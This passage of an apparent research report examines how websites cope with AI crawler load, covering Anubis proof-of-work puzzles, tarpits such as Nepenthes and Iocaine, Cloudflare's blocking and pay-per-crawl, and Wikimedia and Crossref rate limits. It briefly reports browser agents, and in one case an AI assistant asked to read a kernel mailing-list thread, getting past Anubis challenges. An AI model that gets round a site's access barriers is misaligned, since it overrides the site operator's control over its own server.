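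Researchers had raised the same objection to earlier uses of proof of work. *Revisiting Client Puzzles for State Exhaustion Attacks Resilience* (2018) cites an economic analysis by Laurie and Clayton that argued against using proof of work to stop spam. *ScrambleSuit* (2013), which describes a tool for evading internet censorship, rejects puzzles because any puzzle hard enough to hinder a well-equipped censor would probably be impractical for users too. The 2018 paper still found puzzles useful against floods of connection requests.

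Raising the difficulty doesn't solve the problem, because each extra zero multiplies the work by 16 for readers as well as crawlers. A challenge that cost a crawler even a tenth of a cent per pass would have to require seven zeros, and the faster phone in the table would take about 45 minutes to solve it.

Programmers debated Ormandy's post in *Why are anime catgirls blocking my access to the Linux kernel?*, a Lobsters thread started by Helithumper. One commenter defended Anubis, arguing that it makes a client spend more time on a request than the server does. That isn't true of a capable scraper at git.kernel.org, where a commit page takes about 0.68 seconds of processor time. The cloud machine solves a puzzle with five zeros in half a second, so if the pass covers three pages, the scraper spends 0.17 seconds on each. The puzzle would need six zeros to make the scraper spend more time than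 the server.

### Why many crawlers failed anyway

Anubis still worked at many sites, most likely because the crawlers visiting them couldn't run its challenge. Iaso writes that the most common AI scrapers can't run JavaScript, and that many of the others lack the newer browser features Anubis needs. A scraper that solves the challenge gets in because "at that point they are functionally a browser".

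Fayolle and colleagues put Anubis in front of one of their test websites in early 2026. It stopped all three simple download programs they tried, which can't run scripts, but let through all three browser automation tools and all six AI agents. The download programs also sent their own names, which Anubis checked before issuing a challenge, and the researchers think this probably contributed to the result. The difference between programs with and without a browser still fits Iaso's explanation.

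Even a trivial obstacle can stop a program that wasn't written to handle it. One Lobsters commenter guessed that at least 10% of Anubis's effect came from crawlers failing on the unfamiliar page, and another put it close to 100%. For 20 years, the second commenter's blog has asked people to type a password, printed beside the box, before they post a comment. The prompt has blocked tens of thousands of spam messages and let through a couple of dozen. The commenter expected it to work much less well if 100,000 blogs used the same one, because someone would then write a program to answer it.

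On this view, the puzzle protects a site as long as Anubis is too rare for crawler developers to bother solving it. One reply to kernel.org's announcement suggested setting the difficulty to one zero, since anybody who started solving the puzzles could easily speed up SHA-256. The commenter's own tool uses Scrypt, a function that also needs a lot of memory. This would probably narrow the gap in solving speed between phones and servers, but a crawler could still solve one puzzle and use the resulting pass to fetch many pages.

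Iaso partly agrees with the critics. The documentation calls the puzzle "a hack", a placeholder that allows time to develop ways of recognising automated browsers. In Slashdot's *The Open-Source Software Saving the Internet From AI Bot Scrapers*, Iaso calls Anubis an "uncaptcha" that makes visitors do cryptographic calculations to prove that they can run JavaScript. For this purpose, whether a crawler can run scripts matters much more than how much computing the calculation takes.

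The reports of success fit either explanation. Journal.fi, a Finnish platform for scholarly journals, reported a 60–70% fall in traffic in the forum thread *Traffic management and bot protection for the OAPEN Library and DOAB*. In *Snapshot of the load ap.space sees from AI crawlers*, julian reports that page views on a social-media forum dropped by about 92% when the administrator switched Anubis back on. Julian counts all the lost traffic as bots, but, as with GNOME's 97%, the drop would also include any people who failed the test or gave up. Neither figure shows why the crawlers stopped, or whether they later came back with better software.

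Within months of Anubis's release, scrapers at Codeberg, another code-hosting site, had learned to solve its challenges, according to news relayed in an August 2025 post to Debian's mailing list. In a discussion of Codeberg's report, Corbet of LWN wrote that he had always expected this, and that it was one reason he hadn't been tempted to add such a system to his site. In November 2025, Brucker (2025), in *More attacks by dump AI-bots*, still reported "quite some success" with Anubis on his own server, but he expected crawlers to add solvers once enough websites used it.

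### Kernel.org, April 2025 to August 2026

The Linux kernel's websites are the best record of how the test held up over time. Ryabitsev announced in spring 2025 that he would install proof-of-work proxies. He disliked the idea but thought the alternatives, including dependence on a particular vendor, were worse. He set the difficulty at four zeros and switched Anubis on at the start of April.

Almost a week later, when somebody asked whether it had reduced the load, Ryabitsev-Prime replied, "Yes, dramatically," and called it the most effective way to deal with crawlers at the time. He gave no figures for that first reduction.

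By August 2026, bots were solving puzzles that required five zeros. Ryabitsev-Prime wrote that requiring six would make the site usable only by "extremely patient people". Based on the table above, the faster phone would need almost three minutes to solve a six-zero puzzle. If the computation had been keeping crawlers away, going from four zeros to five, which makes the puzzle 16 times as hard, should have deterred more of them than it did.

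The site was still turning away 45% of requests, according to Ryabitsev-Prime, including those stopped by checks other than Anubis, such as a filter for rarely used combinations of settings. *Kernel.org Battles AI Crawlers Generating Millions of Daily Requests* puts the figure at two-thirds and attributes it to Anubis.

The remaining scraper requests keep 14 to 16 processor cores busy. Serving the blocked requests would have occupied another 11 to 32 cores if they were for similar pages. The estimate is rough because a bot that fails may retry and be counted several times. But it suggests that even a test many bots can pass saves the site a good deal of processing, since sending the challenge page takes far less than building a commit page.

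The scrapers that get through pay little for their passes, even though they leave most of each pass unused. Ryabitsev-Prime found that an address typically makes three or four requests before it disappears, with nearly a week left on its pass. If about 2 million requests get through each day and each pass covers three, the scrapers need some 670,000 passes a day. At five zeros, these would take 93 hours of processor time on machines like Ormandy's and cost under $3. Even if every page needed its own pass, the total would be about $8 a day. At the same hourly price, the site's 14 to 16 cores would cost $10 to $12 a day.

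It isn't clear whose machines solve the puzzles. Ryabitsev joked that a television working as a residential proxy might catch fire at six zeros, which assumes that the proxy does the calculating. Several readers thought the proxies only relayed the traffic and the scrapers' operators solved the puzzles on their own servers, and Ryabitsev accepted that this was possible. Another reader suggested that scrapers switch to an automated browser when a simple request fails, and then keep the cookie. In each case, the puzzle puts little or no burden on the operator.

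Browsing agents and coding assistants can also pass proof-of-work challenges. In July 2026, the developer Zakaria (2026) asked an AI assistant to read a thread on the kernel's mailing-list archive, and the assistant got past the challenge.

### Readers who fail the test

Anubis shuts out people who have turned off JavaScript or cookies, or whose machines are too old for a modern browser. Iaso acknowledged this trade-off from the start and was "not happy about" it.

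Slow devices can fail too. The phone that managed 1,200 hashes a second at kernel.org soon fell to 12 a second. At that speed, a four-zero challenge would take an hour and a half on average, and the attempt timed out. Another reader's ThinkPad laptop once needed over three minutes on git.kernel.org, while its processor ran at more than 60 degrees. At 100,000 hashes a second, fewer than one in ten million five-zero attempts would take that long, so the laptop's browser was almost certainly calculating far more slowly.

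The effect on people who use assistive software depends on the program. A screen reader that works with an ordinary browser should get through when the browser does, and its user doesn't have to identify pictures or listen to distorted speech, as some CAPTCHAs require. A reading tool that fetches pages itself and can't run scripts may fail. Iaso warned that Anubis would lock out text-only browsers, but a reader who tried one at kernel.org in spring 2025 had no problems, because the browser's name didn't contain "Mozilla". By August, Anubis was blocking Ormandy, who wasn't using a desktop browser either.

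Journal.fi had received no reports of blocked visitors after a few months. That is encouraging for a site with an academic audience, but people who can't open a website may not know whom to tell. Nobody seems to have counted how many readers give up at an Anubis page.

Anubis has also disrupted useful programs. Some kernel developers couldn't download patches with b4 at first, because Ryabitsev had changed some web addresses to install Anubis. An automated testing system was given the challenge because its user-agent string described it as a bot and included a contact address. Ryabitsev advised its developers to use a shorter string that left out both.

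The original version also kept search engines from indexing a site. Techaro, the project's publisher, calls Anubis "a bit of a nuclear response" and warns that it may keep out the Internet Archive. Techaro recommends that most sites use Cloudflare instead, and offers Anubis to those that can't or don't want to.

### Changes to Anubis

Later versions let operators write their own rules and name the bots they want to admit. Techaro has also been working on a shared list of "known good" bots, so that sites can stay in search results without their operators having to find and approve every crawler themselves.

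The default puzzle became easier, going from five zeros in Iaso's announcement to four by August 2025. This cut both a new visitor's average wait and a capable crawler's already small computing cost to a sixteenth of what they had been.

Ormandy also found that Anubis issued a second pass when the same answer was submitted again the next day. The maintainer fixed this flaw within minutes of the report. Anubis also began using random data for its challenges instead of details of the request. But sites have to install such fixes themselves, and a Lobsters commenter noted that kernel.org still seemed to be running an older version.

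In the longer term, Iaso plans to recognise automated browsers by details such as how they draw fonts, so that known legitimate visitors needn't see the puzzle. Ryabitsev reached a similar point at kernel.org, writing in August 2026 that he would have to examine how visitors set up their encrypted connections, though he called it "a losing game". Results from Fayolle and colleagues support his doubts. Four of their six agents had the same connection fingerprints as a person using Chrome when they controlled a real browser on a local computer.

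## Tarpits and decoy pages

A tarpit gives crawlers an endless supply of worthless pages in the hope that they will leave the real site alone, whereas a proof-of-work challenge is meant to keep them out. A tarpit saves the server work only if the decoy pages take much less processing than the real ones and crawlers fetch them instead of real pages, not in addition to them. Both were true on some servers, but one tarpit drew so many requests that it knocked its owner's site offline.

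### How a tarpit works

Crawlers usually enter a tarpit or decoy page through a link that people can't see. Perishable Press publishes a sample link to a folder called /blackhole/. CSS hides the link from readers, and a line in robots.txt tells crawlers to stay out of the folder, so anything that requests it is probably a bot that ignores the rules. The Perishable Press version then bans the visitor, whereas a tarpit sends back a generated page whose links all lead to more generated pages.

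Several readers commenting on Slashdot's *Developer Creates Infinite Maze That Traps AI Training Bots* (2025) recalled that website owners used similar traps years ago against programs that collected email addresses for spam. The best-known tarpit for AI crawlers is Nepenthes, which a pseudonymous developer released in January 2025, according to 404 Media's *Developer Creates Infinite Maze That Traps AI Training Bots*. It can fill its pages with text from a Markov chain, a table of how often one word follows another in some source text. One site owner used Homer's *Iliad* as the source text (*Nepenthes tarpit*, 2025). The generated text looks like English for a few words at a time but makes no sense. Some operators also hope to corrupt AI training data as a protest.

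According to documentation that OSnews quotes, Nepenthes always produces the same page for the same address, so its pages look like ordinary stored files. It deliberately sends them slowly, which wastes the crawler's time and limits how many pages the server has to generate. A reader of LWN (2025) suggested that a decoy server send about 10 bytes a second. At that speed, a five-kilobyte page takes over eight minutes to send.

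The delay slows a large crawler very little, because it can wait for hundreds of other pages at the same time. The server also has to keep each connection open. If 100 requests arrived every second and each took 500 seconds, it would have 50,000 connections open at once.

Iocaine, which the developer Gergely Nagy wrote after seeing Nepenthes, leaves out the delay and quickly sends text that takes little computing power to generate. It checks every request to the site, so it doesn't need a hidden link. Suspected bots get a decoy page, and everyone else gets through. In an interview on the podcast Open Source Security (2026), Nagy explained that each decoy link contains a marker that appears nowhere else. If a visitor that looks exactly like Chrome requests an address with the marker, the address almost certainly came from a bot that had been in the tarpit. Nagy catches disguised crawlers this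 way because they work through addresses that simpler crawlers have collected.

Cloudflare's *Trapping misbehaving bots in an AI Labyrinth* (2025) announced a version for Cloudflare's customers in March 2025. The company generates the decoy pages in advance with an AI model, bases them on real scientific facts and stores them on its own network, so the customer's server doesn't have to generate anything. Only suspected bots get the hidden links to these pages. Cloudflare reasons that no person would go "four links deep" into them, and uses the visits to improve its bot detection. It gave no figures for the load this saved. Fayolle and colleagues note that AI Labyrinth redirects only visitors that Cloudflare has already identified as bots, so it depends on the company's existing detection.

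### When a tarpit saves work

At full capacity, the two virtual processor cores on Nagy's server answered about 600 decoy requests a second. Each request therefore took roughly 3.3 milliseconds of processor time, including the work of the proxy in front of Iocaine.

If a real page takes *r* seconds to build and a decoy takes *d* seconds, the tarpit saves processor time as long as the crawler fetches fewer than *r*/*d* decoys for each real page it skips. The table applies this to processing times from Weird Gloop and git.kernel.org, and to an assumed time for a stored file.

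| Page the crawler would have requested | Processor time | Decoys that take the same time |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison of two old wiki revisions | 1.5 s | About 450 |
| Commit page at git.kernel.org | 0.68 s | About 200 |
| Cached wiki page | 0.02 s | 6 |
| Stored file (assumed) | 0.001 s | 0.3 |

A tarpit can therefore save processor time on a code-hosting site even if it attracts a great many extra requests, but on a site that serves stored files it uses extra processor time even if every decoy replaces a real page.

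Whether decoys replace real requests or add to them depends partly on the site's size. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, ran a test crawler on a small ordinary site and on a local copy of Iocaine. On the ordinary site, it ran out of pages after 395 requests. In Iocaine, each request turned up more than four new addresses, and 5,053 were still waiting when the researchers stopped the crawler at 1,500 requests. A tarpit on the small site could have made the 395-request crawl endless. A crawler would never finish a site with billions of addresses anyway, so decoys there are more likely to replace real pages in its queue.

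Decoys also use bandwidth. In Digiday's *WTF is LLM honeypotting?*, Simon Wistow of Fastly imagines a bot reading 20 million decoy pages in five days and asks what that would cost the host. At Nagy's speed, the pages would take about 18 hours of processor time, or 55 cents at the three cents an hour assumed earlier for Anubis. Sending them could cost more, about $3 for two-kilobyte pages or about $33 for 23-kilobyte pages at Read the Docs' price of about 7 cents per gigabyte. Most companies could afford that, but a simple block would cost almost nothing.

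### Results from three small servers

The clearest report of diversion is a programmer's account that chmaynard relayed in *How a Nonsense Maze Trap Revealed LLM Training Scrapers*. Requests to the programmer's maze of decoy pages grew to 99.9% of the server's traffic, while the total number of requests did not rise. The programmer concluded that the bots had been there all along and the maze had made them easier to spot. Each decoy took only microseconds of processor time, according to a Hacker News discussion copied by frontpage. One reader there questioned whether the visitors were AI crawlers, since programs looking for security holes also follow links.

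The owner of a small code-hosting site published daily request counts on vulpinecitrus.info. On 16 November 2025, with all protection switched off, the site answered 140,713 requests successfully and another 65,763 ended in errors. Three days later, with the Iocaine tarpit running, 3,183 requests reached the site and 731,593 went to the tarpit.

The total was 3.6 times as high, but the server did much less work. Without protection, the site had kept eight processor cores fully busy, using 192 hours of processor time a day. At the speed of Nagy's server, the decoys would have taken about 40 minutes of processor time a day. The server's power use fell from 200 watts to just above 160. The owner estimates that scraping had added about €60 a year to the household's electricity bill.

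It isn't clear how much of the extra traffic the tarpit caused. Traffic had already reached about 543,000 requests on 17 November, when the owner was trying out caching and rate limits. But the owner noticed that waves of requests stopped growing once the server became slow or returned errors, and a tarpit that answers quickly removes that limit.

In one wave, bots sent Nagy's own server about 4,000 requests a second, mostly for images, at decoy addresses the tarpit had created. The server could answer only 600 a second, and at one point 20,000 connections were waiting. The site was offline for a few hours.

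The tarpit had made the bots easy to recognise, so Nagy ended the overload by configuring the proxy to cut the connection whenever an address contained his marker. He leaves this block off some of the time so that he can study the bots' behaviour.

His main argument against blocking is that when he sent error messages, some crawlers came back under other names and in greater numbers. They behaved somewhat better when he sent them nonsense. Cloudflare gives a similar reason for AI Labyrinth. Neither he nor Cloudflare has published a comparison of blocking and decoy pages on the same traffic, so this remains an experienced operator's impression.

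### A billion requests to a company that doesn't exist

Silvers (2026), in *Feeding the Crawlers*, tested how much AI bots would take from a website that did not slow down or block any of them. He built the site for a fictitious company and gave it a valid robots.txt and tens of billions of possible addresses. He presented the results in July 2026 at IETF 126, a standards meeting in Vienna.

The site served a billion requests in five months, an average of about 77 a second, with a peak of about 1,500. The requests were for about 969 million different URLs, so a cache could have answered at most about 3% of them.

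| Bot | Requests | Times it read robots.txt |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's Qwen, as Silvers identifies it | 247.6 million | 91 |
| OpenAI's GPTBot | 150.7 million | 5 |
| Tencent | 97.1 million | 836 |
| Anthropic's ClaudeBot | 63.1 million | 244,916 |
| SemrushBot | 45.7 million | 1,043,673 |
| Amazonbot | 41.6 million | 137 |
| Meta-ExternalAgent | 32.6 million | 1 |
| Applebot | 29.7 million | 15,069 |
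| Googlebot, including its mobile version | 5.6 million | 8,211 |

Silvers says the five busiest bots made more than 75% of requests, but these counts add up to only 604 million, or about 60%. The first row, which Silvers attributes to Qwen, is also less certain than most of the others. The bot's requests are disguised as Chrome visits arriving from Google, and Alibaba rents servers to other companies, so one of them could be running it. The bot's traffic jumped every hour on the hour and once overwhelmed the server.

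The right-hand column shows that the crawlers differed widely in how often they read robots.txt. It doesn't show whether they obeyed it, because Silvers says only that the file was valid, not that it forbade anything. A crawler that re-read the file every 24 hours, as the standard expects, would have fetched it about 150 times in five months from a single host, and Silvers's site had at least 25 subdomains. GPTBot read it only five times, though it may have shared copies with OpenAI's search crawler, which read it 194,888 times.

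The subdomains probably increased the traffic. Sixteen of them, presented as single-year archives of the company, received 9.3 to 10.5 million requests each. Silvers suspects that many bots treat each subdomain as a separate website. If so, a crawler that limits itself to one request a second per site could send 25 a second to a single server.

The experiment shows that crawlers will take an enormous amount of worthless text, but not whether decoys divert them from real pages, because Silvers had no real pages to protect. GPTBot and ClaudeBot fetched almost 214 million pages between them, though both had obeyed complete bans in controlled tests. A crawler that follows a site's rules can evidently still waste the site's capacity when those rules allow it in.

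### Visitors caught by mistake

A hidden link tests whether a crawler obeys robots.txt only if robots.txt forbids the linked page. Zhang and colleagues found that the public Nepenthes site forbids only its download folders, so a crawler that obeys robots.txt can still enter the maze. Common Crawl, the free web archive, captured pages from the site 511 times between January and June 2026. Its crawler had obeyed robots.txt in the test by Liu and colleagues, so it may well have done so here. LWN warns that tarpits may also trap search engine crawlers, and a site that traps them could disappear from search results.

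Iocaine can also send bots to the tarpit because of their names, even if they have broken no rule. On the code-hosting site and five others with the same owner, bots on a public list of AI crawlers made about three-quarters of the requests that reached the tarpit. OpenAI's and Anthropic's bots were among the most active. Unless the sites had already banned these bots in robots.txt, a few lines there would probably have removed much of this traffic without decoys.

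The owner's earlier block list included ChatGPT-User, so someone who asked ChatGPT about a project on the site could have received an answer based on nonsense. People can also follow a hidden link by accident. A commenter in the Hacker News discussion pointed out that a link meant to fool a crawler may also fool someone using a screen reader.

The objection that tarpits waste energy is stronger for some sites than for others. The United Nations University (UNU) warns that the extra server load and energy use may outweigh a tarpit's benefits. The code-hosting site's own server used less electricity with a tarpit, but on a site that serves stored files, decoys would mostly add to electricity use. In both cases, the crawler's machines and the network still use energy to move and store worthless text.

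### Do crawlers notice, and do their operators care?

Silvers's results show that some of the largest crawlers do get caught in tarpits, although Googlebot's comparatively small count may mean that Google's limits work better. When Nepenthes appeared, several Slashdot readers had predicted that no competent crawler would get caught in it, because developers had dealt with endless sites for decades.

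Hidden links are still easy to avoid because a crawler can skip any link that a browser wouldn't display, and Cloudflare acknowledges that bots now look for such links. *WebMaze* (Zeng, Luo and Li, 2026) tries to solve this with decoys that copy the menus, forms and code of the real site, so that a bot that avoids them risks missing real pages too. On 12 web applications, decoys made up an average of 93% of the different pages that three AI-driven scanners requested. Even when the researchers told the scanners how the decoys worked, the average stayed above 85%. But these scanners were looking for security holes, and a bulk crawler that collects only text may behave differently.

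There is little evidence that tarpits change how crawler operators behave. Wistow hopes that decoys will make careless scraping unprofitable. At one point, Nagy was serving about 30 million decoy requests a day. At two kilobytes each, that is 60 gigabytes, which would cost a scraper only $300 a day at an assumed proxy price of $5 per gigabyte. Crawlers that use their own servers pay much less.

Crawlers kept visiting Silvers's site for all five months, and Common Crawl was still storing Nepenthes pages more than a year after the program's release. Tarpits may be too rare to matter to crawler operators. One commenter in the Hacker News discussion thought AI companies wouldn't care if 0.02% of what they collected was garbage, but would care a great deal if 80% was.

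## Blocking, logins and paid access

Once a site or its CDN has recognised a bot, it can refuse the request, which takes less work than sending a decoy page. The saving is rarely measured, but the Czech online shop in Lupa.cz's report needed twelve processor cores instead of five during its twelve days without bot protection. That would mean the bots it normally blocks caused 58% of the load on those days.

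At the three cents an hour assumed earlier for a processor core, seven extra cores cost about $150 a month, which most shops could afford. The saving matters more when a server has no cores to spare. A shop's eight-core server could comfortably handle traffic that needs five cores but would fail under traffic that needs twelve.

The load rose as soon as the protection was turned off, so a busy fortnight is unlikely to explain the increase. But the protection stopped all kinds of bots, and blocking only AI companies' bots would presumably have reduced the load less.

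A crawler's total requests can grow even as more sites block it. In mid-2025, Cloudflare reported that OpenAI's GPTBot was reaching 28.97% of the sites on its network, down from 35.46% a year earlier, as more customers blocked it. GPTBot's total requests grew over the same year. Even if the total had stayed level, the sites it still reached would have received 22% more requests on average. OpenAI may have been expanding its crawl anyway, so this doesn't prove that blocking shifted traffic to open sites.

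### Cloudflare's default settings

In July 2025, Cloudflare began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers, and existing customers could turn on blocking with one click, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Cloudflare To Block AI Crawlers By Default & Pay Per Crawl Model* (2025). The default matters because many site owners never change it. Publishers welcomed the change mainly as a way to get paid. In Cloudflare's press release, Roger Lynch of the magazine publisher Condé Nast called it a step towards "a fair value exchange".

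A year later, Lee and Becker's *Your site, your rules* announced a new Cloudflare plan for 15 September 2026. Cloudflare would sort AI bots by whether they search, train models or act for a user. On new sites, it would allow search crawlers on every page but block training crawlers and agents on pages with ads. Lee and Becker reason that an ad shows the owner wants a person to see the page. Cloudflare would also treat a crawler that collects pages for both search and training as a training crawler, so anyone who blocked training would also block Googlebot.

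Cloudflare softened the plan before it took effect. Search Engine Journal's *Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow AI Training Without Blocking Googlebot* explains that sites that already blocked training moved to a new setting, "Disallow AI Training". This setting blocks crawlers that only train models but lets Googlebot, Bingbot and Applebot in for search. Where a crawler's operator supports it, the setting also puts a request in robots.txt not to train on the site's pages. Site owners can still block these three crawlers completely, but then they lose the search traffic the crawlers bring.

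The two settings have very different effects on server load. In Cloudflare's third-quarter figures, training crawlers made about 47% of verified AI crawler requests and mixed-use crawlers about 39%. On a site with that mix, the new setting would stop about 47% of those requests, while blocking both groups would stop about 86%. Refusing training does not reduce the number of pages Googlebot fetches.

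For open-source projects and wikis, Cloudflare's new recommendation is more permissive than its 2025 default. The company offers new sites that carry no ads a preset that allows search, training and agent traffic, because most such sites already allow all three. A volunteer wiki that accepts the preset lets in GPTBot and ClaudeBot, and its owner would need to know about the risk of overload to choose a stricter setting.

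Cloudflare also labels some crawler operators "Accountable". To qualify, they must offer ways to opt out of training and AI summaries, show site owners how their pages are used, and promise that opting out of training won't hurt the site's search rankings. None of these conditions limits how fast a crawler may request pages, so an operator could meet them all and still overload a small server.

### How pay-per-crawl works

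Pay-per-crawl, which Cloudflare launched in private beta in July 2025, lets a site charge a crawler instead of simply blocking it. Cloudflare's *Introducing pay per crawl* (2025) describes the exchange:

1. The crawler requests a page and signs the request to prove who runs it.
2. If the owner charges that crawler, Cloudflare withholds the page and answers with status 402, "Payment Required", and a price.
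3. The crawler can repeat the request with a line that accepts the price.
4. Cloudflare checks the request, sends the page with the usual success code, 200, and records the charge.
5. Cloudflare later adds up the charges, bills the crawler's operator and pays the site owner.

A crawler can skip the first refusal by stating the most it will pay. If it offers half a cent and the page costs a fifth of a cent, it pays a fifth of a cent. If the page costs more than the offer, the crawler gets a 402 response with the price.

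The signature uses a scheme called Web Bot Auth. The operator creates a pair of cryptographic keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other at an address registered with Cloudflare. The crawler signs its requests with the secret key, and Cloudflare checks the signatures with the public one. Somebody who knows only the crawler's name can copy its user-agent string but can't forge its signature. In Cloudflare's sample, the signature also expires after an hour and contains a one-time code, which makes a copied request hard to reuse.

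Since December 2025, the signature must also cover the price the crawler accepts, according to Cloudflare (2025). Otherwise, someone who intercepted a request could raise that price from a tenth of a cent to a dollar without invalidating the signature.

The exchange can reduce a site's load even if the crawler doesn't pay. A crawler without a billing account gets the same 402 response, which Cloudflare describes as equivalent to a block with an invitation to do business later. Cloudflare sends this response itself, so the site's own server doesn't have to build the page.

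If crawlers did pay, the income would easily cover the cost of processing their requests. The minimum price is $0.001 per page, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google's AI Payment Pilot Vs. Cloudflare & Microsoft Models*. That is 80 times the cost of comparing old wiki revisions when the comparison takes 1.5 seconds of processor time. At three cents an hour, that much processor time costs about $0.0000125.

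The 2025 version charges one flat price across the whole site, so a large file can cost more to send than the crawler pays for it. Read the Docs paid roughly 7 cents per gigabyte for bandwidth. At that rate, a 100-megabyte archive costs about $0.007 to send, and a site charging the minimum price would lose money on every download of it.

### Who pays, and for what

No published figure shows how much pay-per-crawl has earned for site owners or whether it has reduced their load. Cloudflare's newer product, Pay Per Use, "takes the place of" pay-per-crawl, according to AdExchanger's *Making AI Pay Its Way, With Cloudflare*. Cloudflare concluded that crawling is a crude measure of value, since an AI company might fetch a page once and cite it in thousands of answers, or fetch it repeatedly and never use it. Under Pay Per Use, AI companies propose what they will pay for, such as using a page to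 answer a question, and publishers accept or refuse.

Charging AI companies only when a page contributes to an answer may be a fairer way to price an article, but it gives them less reason than pay-per-crawl does to limit the load on a site's server. Under pay-per-crawl, fetching a page 1,000 times costs at least a dollar. If a company pays only for use, it can fetch the page 1,000 times, use it once and pay once, even though the site has to serve all 1,000 requests.

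Cloudflare has kept per-request charging in a separate product, the Monetization Gateway. In July it opened a waiting list for the gateway, which lets owners charge for web pages, datasets and other resources (Lohe, 2026, *Announcing the Monetization Gateway*). Payments use stablecoins, which are digital tokens tied to an ordinary currency, and x402, an open protocol named after the HTTP 402 status code. The gateway was in closed beta by the start of October (Southern, 2026, *Cloudflare Moves Monetization Gateway & Pay Per Use Into Beta*).

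One website owner tried the same protocol without waiting for Cloudflare. Search Engine Journal's *I Made My Website Charge AI Agents A Penny Per Page* describes five successful payments on 15 September 2026, including one by Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. The owner's own agents made all five payments, using test tokens with no monetary value. The trial shows that the payment process works, but it doesn't show that any AI company wants to use it.

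| Arrangement | Who pays | What triggers a payment | Status and published income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay-per-crawl | Crawler operators | Each page delivered | Private beta from July 2025; no figure |
| Pay Per Use | AI companies | A use of the content that the buyer reports | Beta; no figure |
| Monetization Gateway | Operators of AI agents | Each request | Closed beta; no figure |
| Google's pilot | Google | A significant contribution to an AI answer | Pilot; no figure |
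| Wikimedia Enterprise | 16 commercial customers | Contracts for high-volume access | $13.1 million in the year to June 2026 |

One deal is aimed more directly at reducing wasted requests. Cloudflare's chief executive said in November that OpenAI pays for hints that tell its crawler when pages have changed (Southern, 2026, *Cloudflare CEO Likens AI Agent Optimization To A New Version Of SEO*). If 1,000 of a site's 100,000 pages change each day, a crawler that checks every page daily makes 100,000 requests, but one with reliable hints needs only 1,000. Hints would be especially useful for old wiki revisions, which never change, though a crawler would still have to fetch each one once. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how many requests hints save.

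### Licences and preferences in robots.txt

Really Simple Licensing (RSL) lets a site state its price without choosing a payment company. A group of publishers and web companies launched it in September 2025, and version 1.0 followed that December. The site owner adds a line to robots.txt that points to a file of licence terms, which can require attribution, a subscription, or a fee per crawl or per AI answer. A crawler can ignore these terms just as it can ignore robots.txt, so the price has no effect on load unless a separate system blocks crawlers whose operators haven't agreed to pay.

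The IETF's standard for AI preferences was still "under development" in September 2026, according to Cloudflare, more than a year and a half after the IETF set up its working group. Lee and Becker describe a robots.txt signal that Cloudflare has introduced in the meantime. It lets site owners say whether a bot must store nothing, may quote and link to a page, or may reproduce it in full. Like the shared training signal, it applies only to what happens to a page after the server has sent it.

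An IETF working group has also taken up Web Bot Auth. Of the three schemes, it is the most useful to an overloaded site, because an operator can limit a signed crawler's requests without also limiting clients that impersonate it or share its network.

### Wikimedia's limits

Wikimedia offers its content for free and mostly wants to control how programs fetch it. In a planning note on Phabricator, the organisation's task tracker, its engineers predicted that scrapers blocked on the website would move to the APIs. If they did, the fall in page requests would look like a success even though the load had only moved to other machines.

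The Foundation therefore announced limits across all its APIs on 2 March 2026. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Add support for new global API limits* (2026) gives the aim as reducing unidentified requests from about 33% of API requests. MediaWiki's *Wikimedia APIs/Rate limits* sets the hourly allowance by how well a client identifies itself:

| Client | Requests an hour |
|---|---|
| Identified only by an IP address | 500 |
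| Browser whose user hasn't logged in | 1,000 |
| Logged-in bot | 10,000 |
| Approved bot, known client or program on Wikimedia's own cloud | "Very high" |

These limits make it slow to copy articles one at a time. Copying seven million articles, about as many as the English Wikipedia has, would take a developer 583 days as an unidentified client and 29 days as a logged-in bot. A bulk download is much easier for both the developer and the site.

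Per-address limits do much less against scrapers that spread their requests across many addresses. With a limit of 500 requests an hour, a million addresses could make 500 million requests an hour without any of them exceeding it. The scrapers at LWN and git.kernel.org made only a few requests from each address, so such a limit would not have stopped them.

The limits did stop some volunteers' tools from working. The first limits took effect on 12 March, and the next day Piotr Gackowski, who had been making more than 100,000 edits a month for three years, wrote that two of his tools had effectively stopped working. If he edits for four hours a day, he makes over 800 edits an hour. If each edit takes two requests from a browser that isn't logged in to the API, he would send over 1,600 requests an hour, above the limit of 1,000. Kinzler (2026), a Wikimedia engineer, replied that the Foundation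 didn't want to break such tools but "can't distinguish them from commercial scrapers". He proposed that users log in or that the tools move to Wikimedia's cloud.

Wikimedia's new rate limits also caused trouble for OpenRefine, a program for cleaning data. In *Wikidata reconciliation service changes / Wikimedia rate limits*, the volunteers who maintain it discussed how to keep its Wikidata matching service running. The service ran on a private server, set up as a backup when Wikimedia's cloud was unreliable. The private server now redirects requests to that cloud because the cloud is exempt from the limits.

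Identifying a program properly didn't always prevent it from being blocked. Geneea, a company that uses Wikimedia's own software to keep a copy of Wikidata up to date, reported on Wikimedia Phabricator that its updater had been blocked since about the start of 2026, although it gave a name and contact address as the rules require. The URL in its error message includes a changing "nocache" number, which presumably makes every request a cache miss, so a legitimate program can apparently put the same kind of load on servers as a scraper.

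The Foundation doesn't appear to have updated the 33% figure. Even a large fall would be hard to interpret, because a client that logs in is no longer counted as unidentified, even if it makes as many requests as before.

### Wikimedia's paying customers

Companies that need more can buy access through Wikimedia Enterprise. It had revenue of $13.1 million in the year to June 2026, up 58%, and a net profit of $7.4 million, according to Wikimedia Enterprise (2026). Its 16 paying customers paid an average of about $820,000 each, though a few large contracts account for much of the growth. Newly announced customers include Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity. Google was already a partner, according to Wikimedia Enterprise's *Wikipedia 25th Anniversary Enterprise Partners Announcement* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic are on neither list, but customers may stay anonymous.

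This is the best evidence that AI companies will pay for content they could copy for free. In return, they get a faster, more dependable supply, guaranteed by contract. The effect on server load is less clear. The financial report states that the contracts have helped reduce the burden of scraping, but gives no figure. In March, eight months into the same financial year, the Foundation still described the load as unsustainable.

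Few other sites could copy this model. Enterprise has 21 permanent staff, cost $5.7 million to run, and sells data that nearly every AI developer wants. A water-quality database or a small code-hosting site has no comparable product.

### Crossref's limits by type of request

Small sites could adopt a cheaper method used by Crossref, which keeps records of scholarly publications. Since 21 July 2026, Crossref has limited requests according to how much work they cause. *Refining REST API limits for improved stability and reliability* (2026) lists the limits for anonymous users as five single-record lookups and one search that returns a list per second. Users who give an email address get ten lookups and three searches per second.

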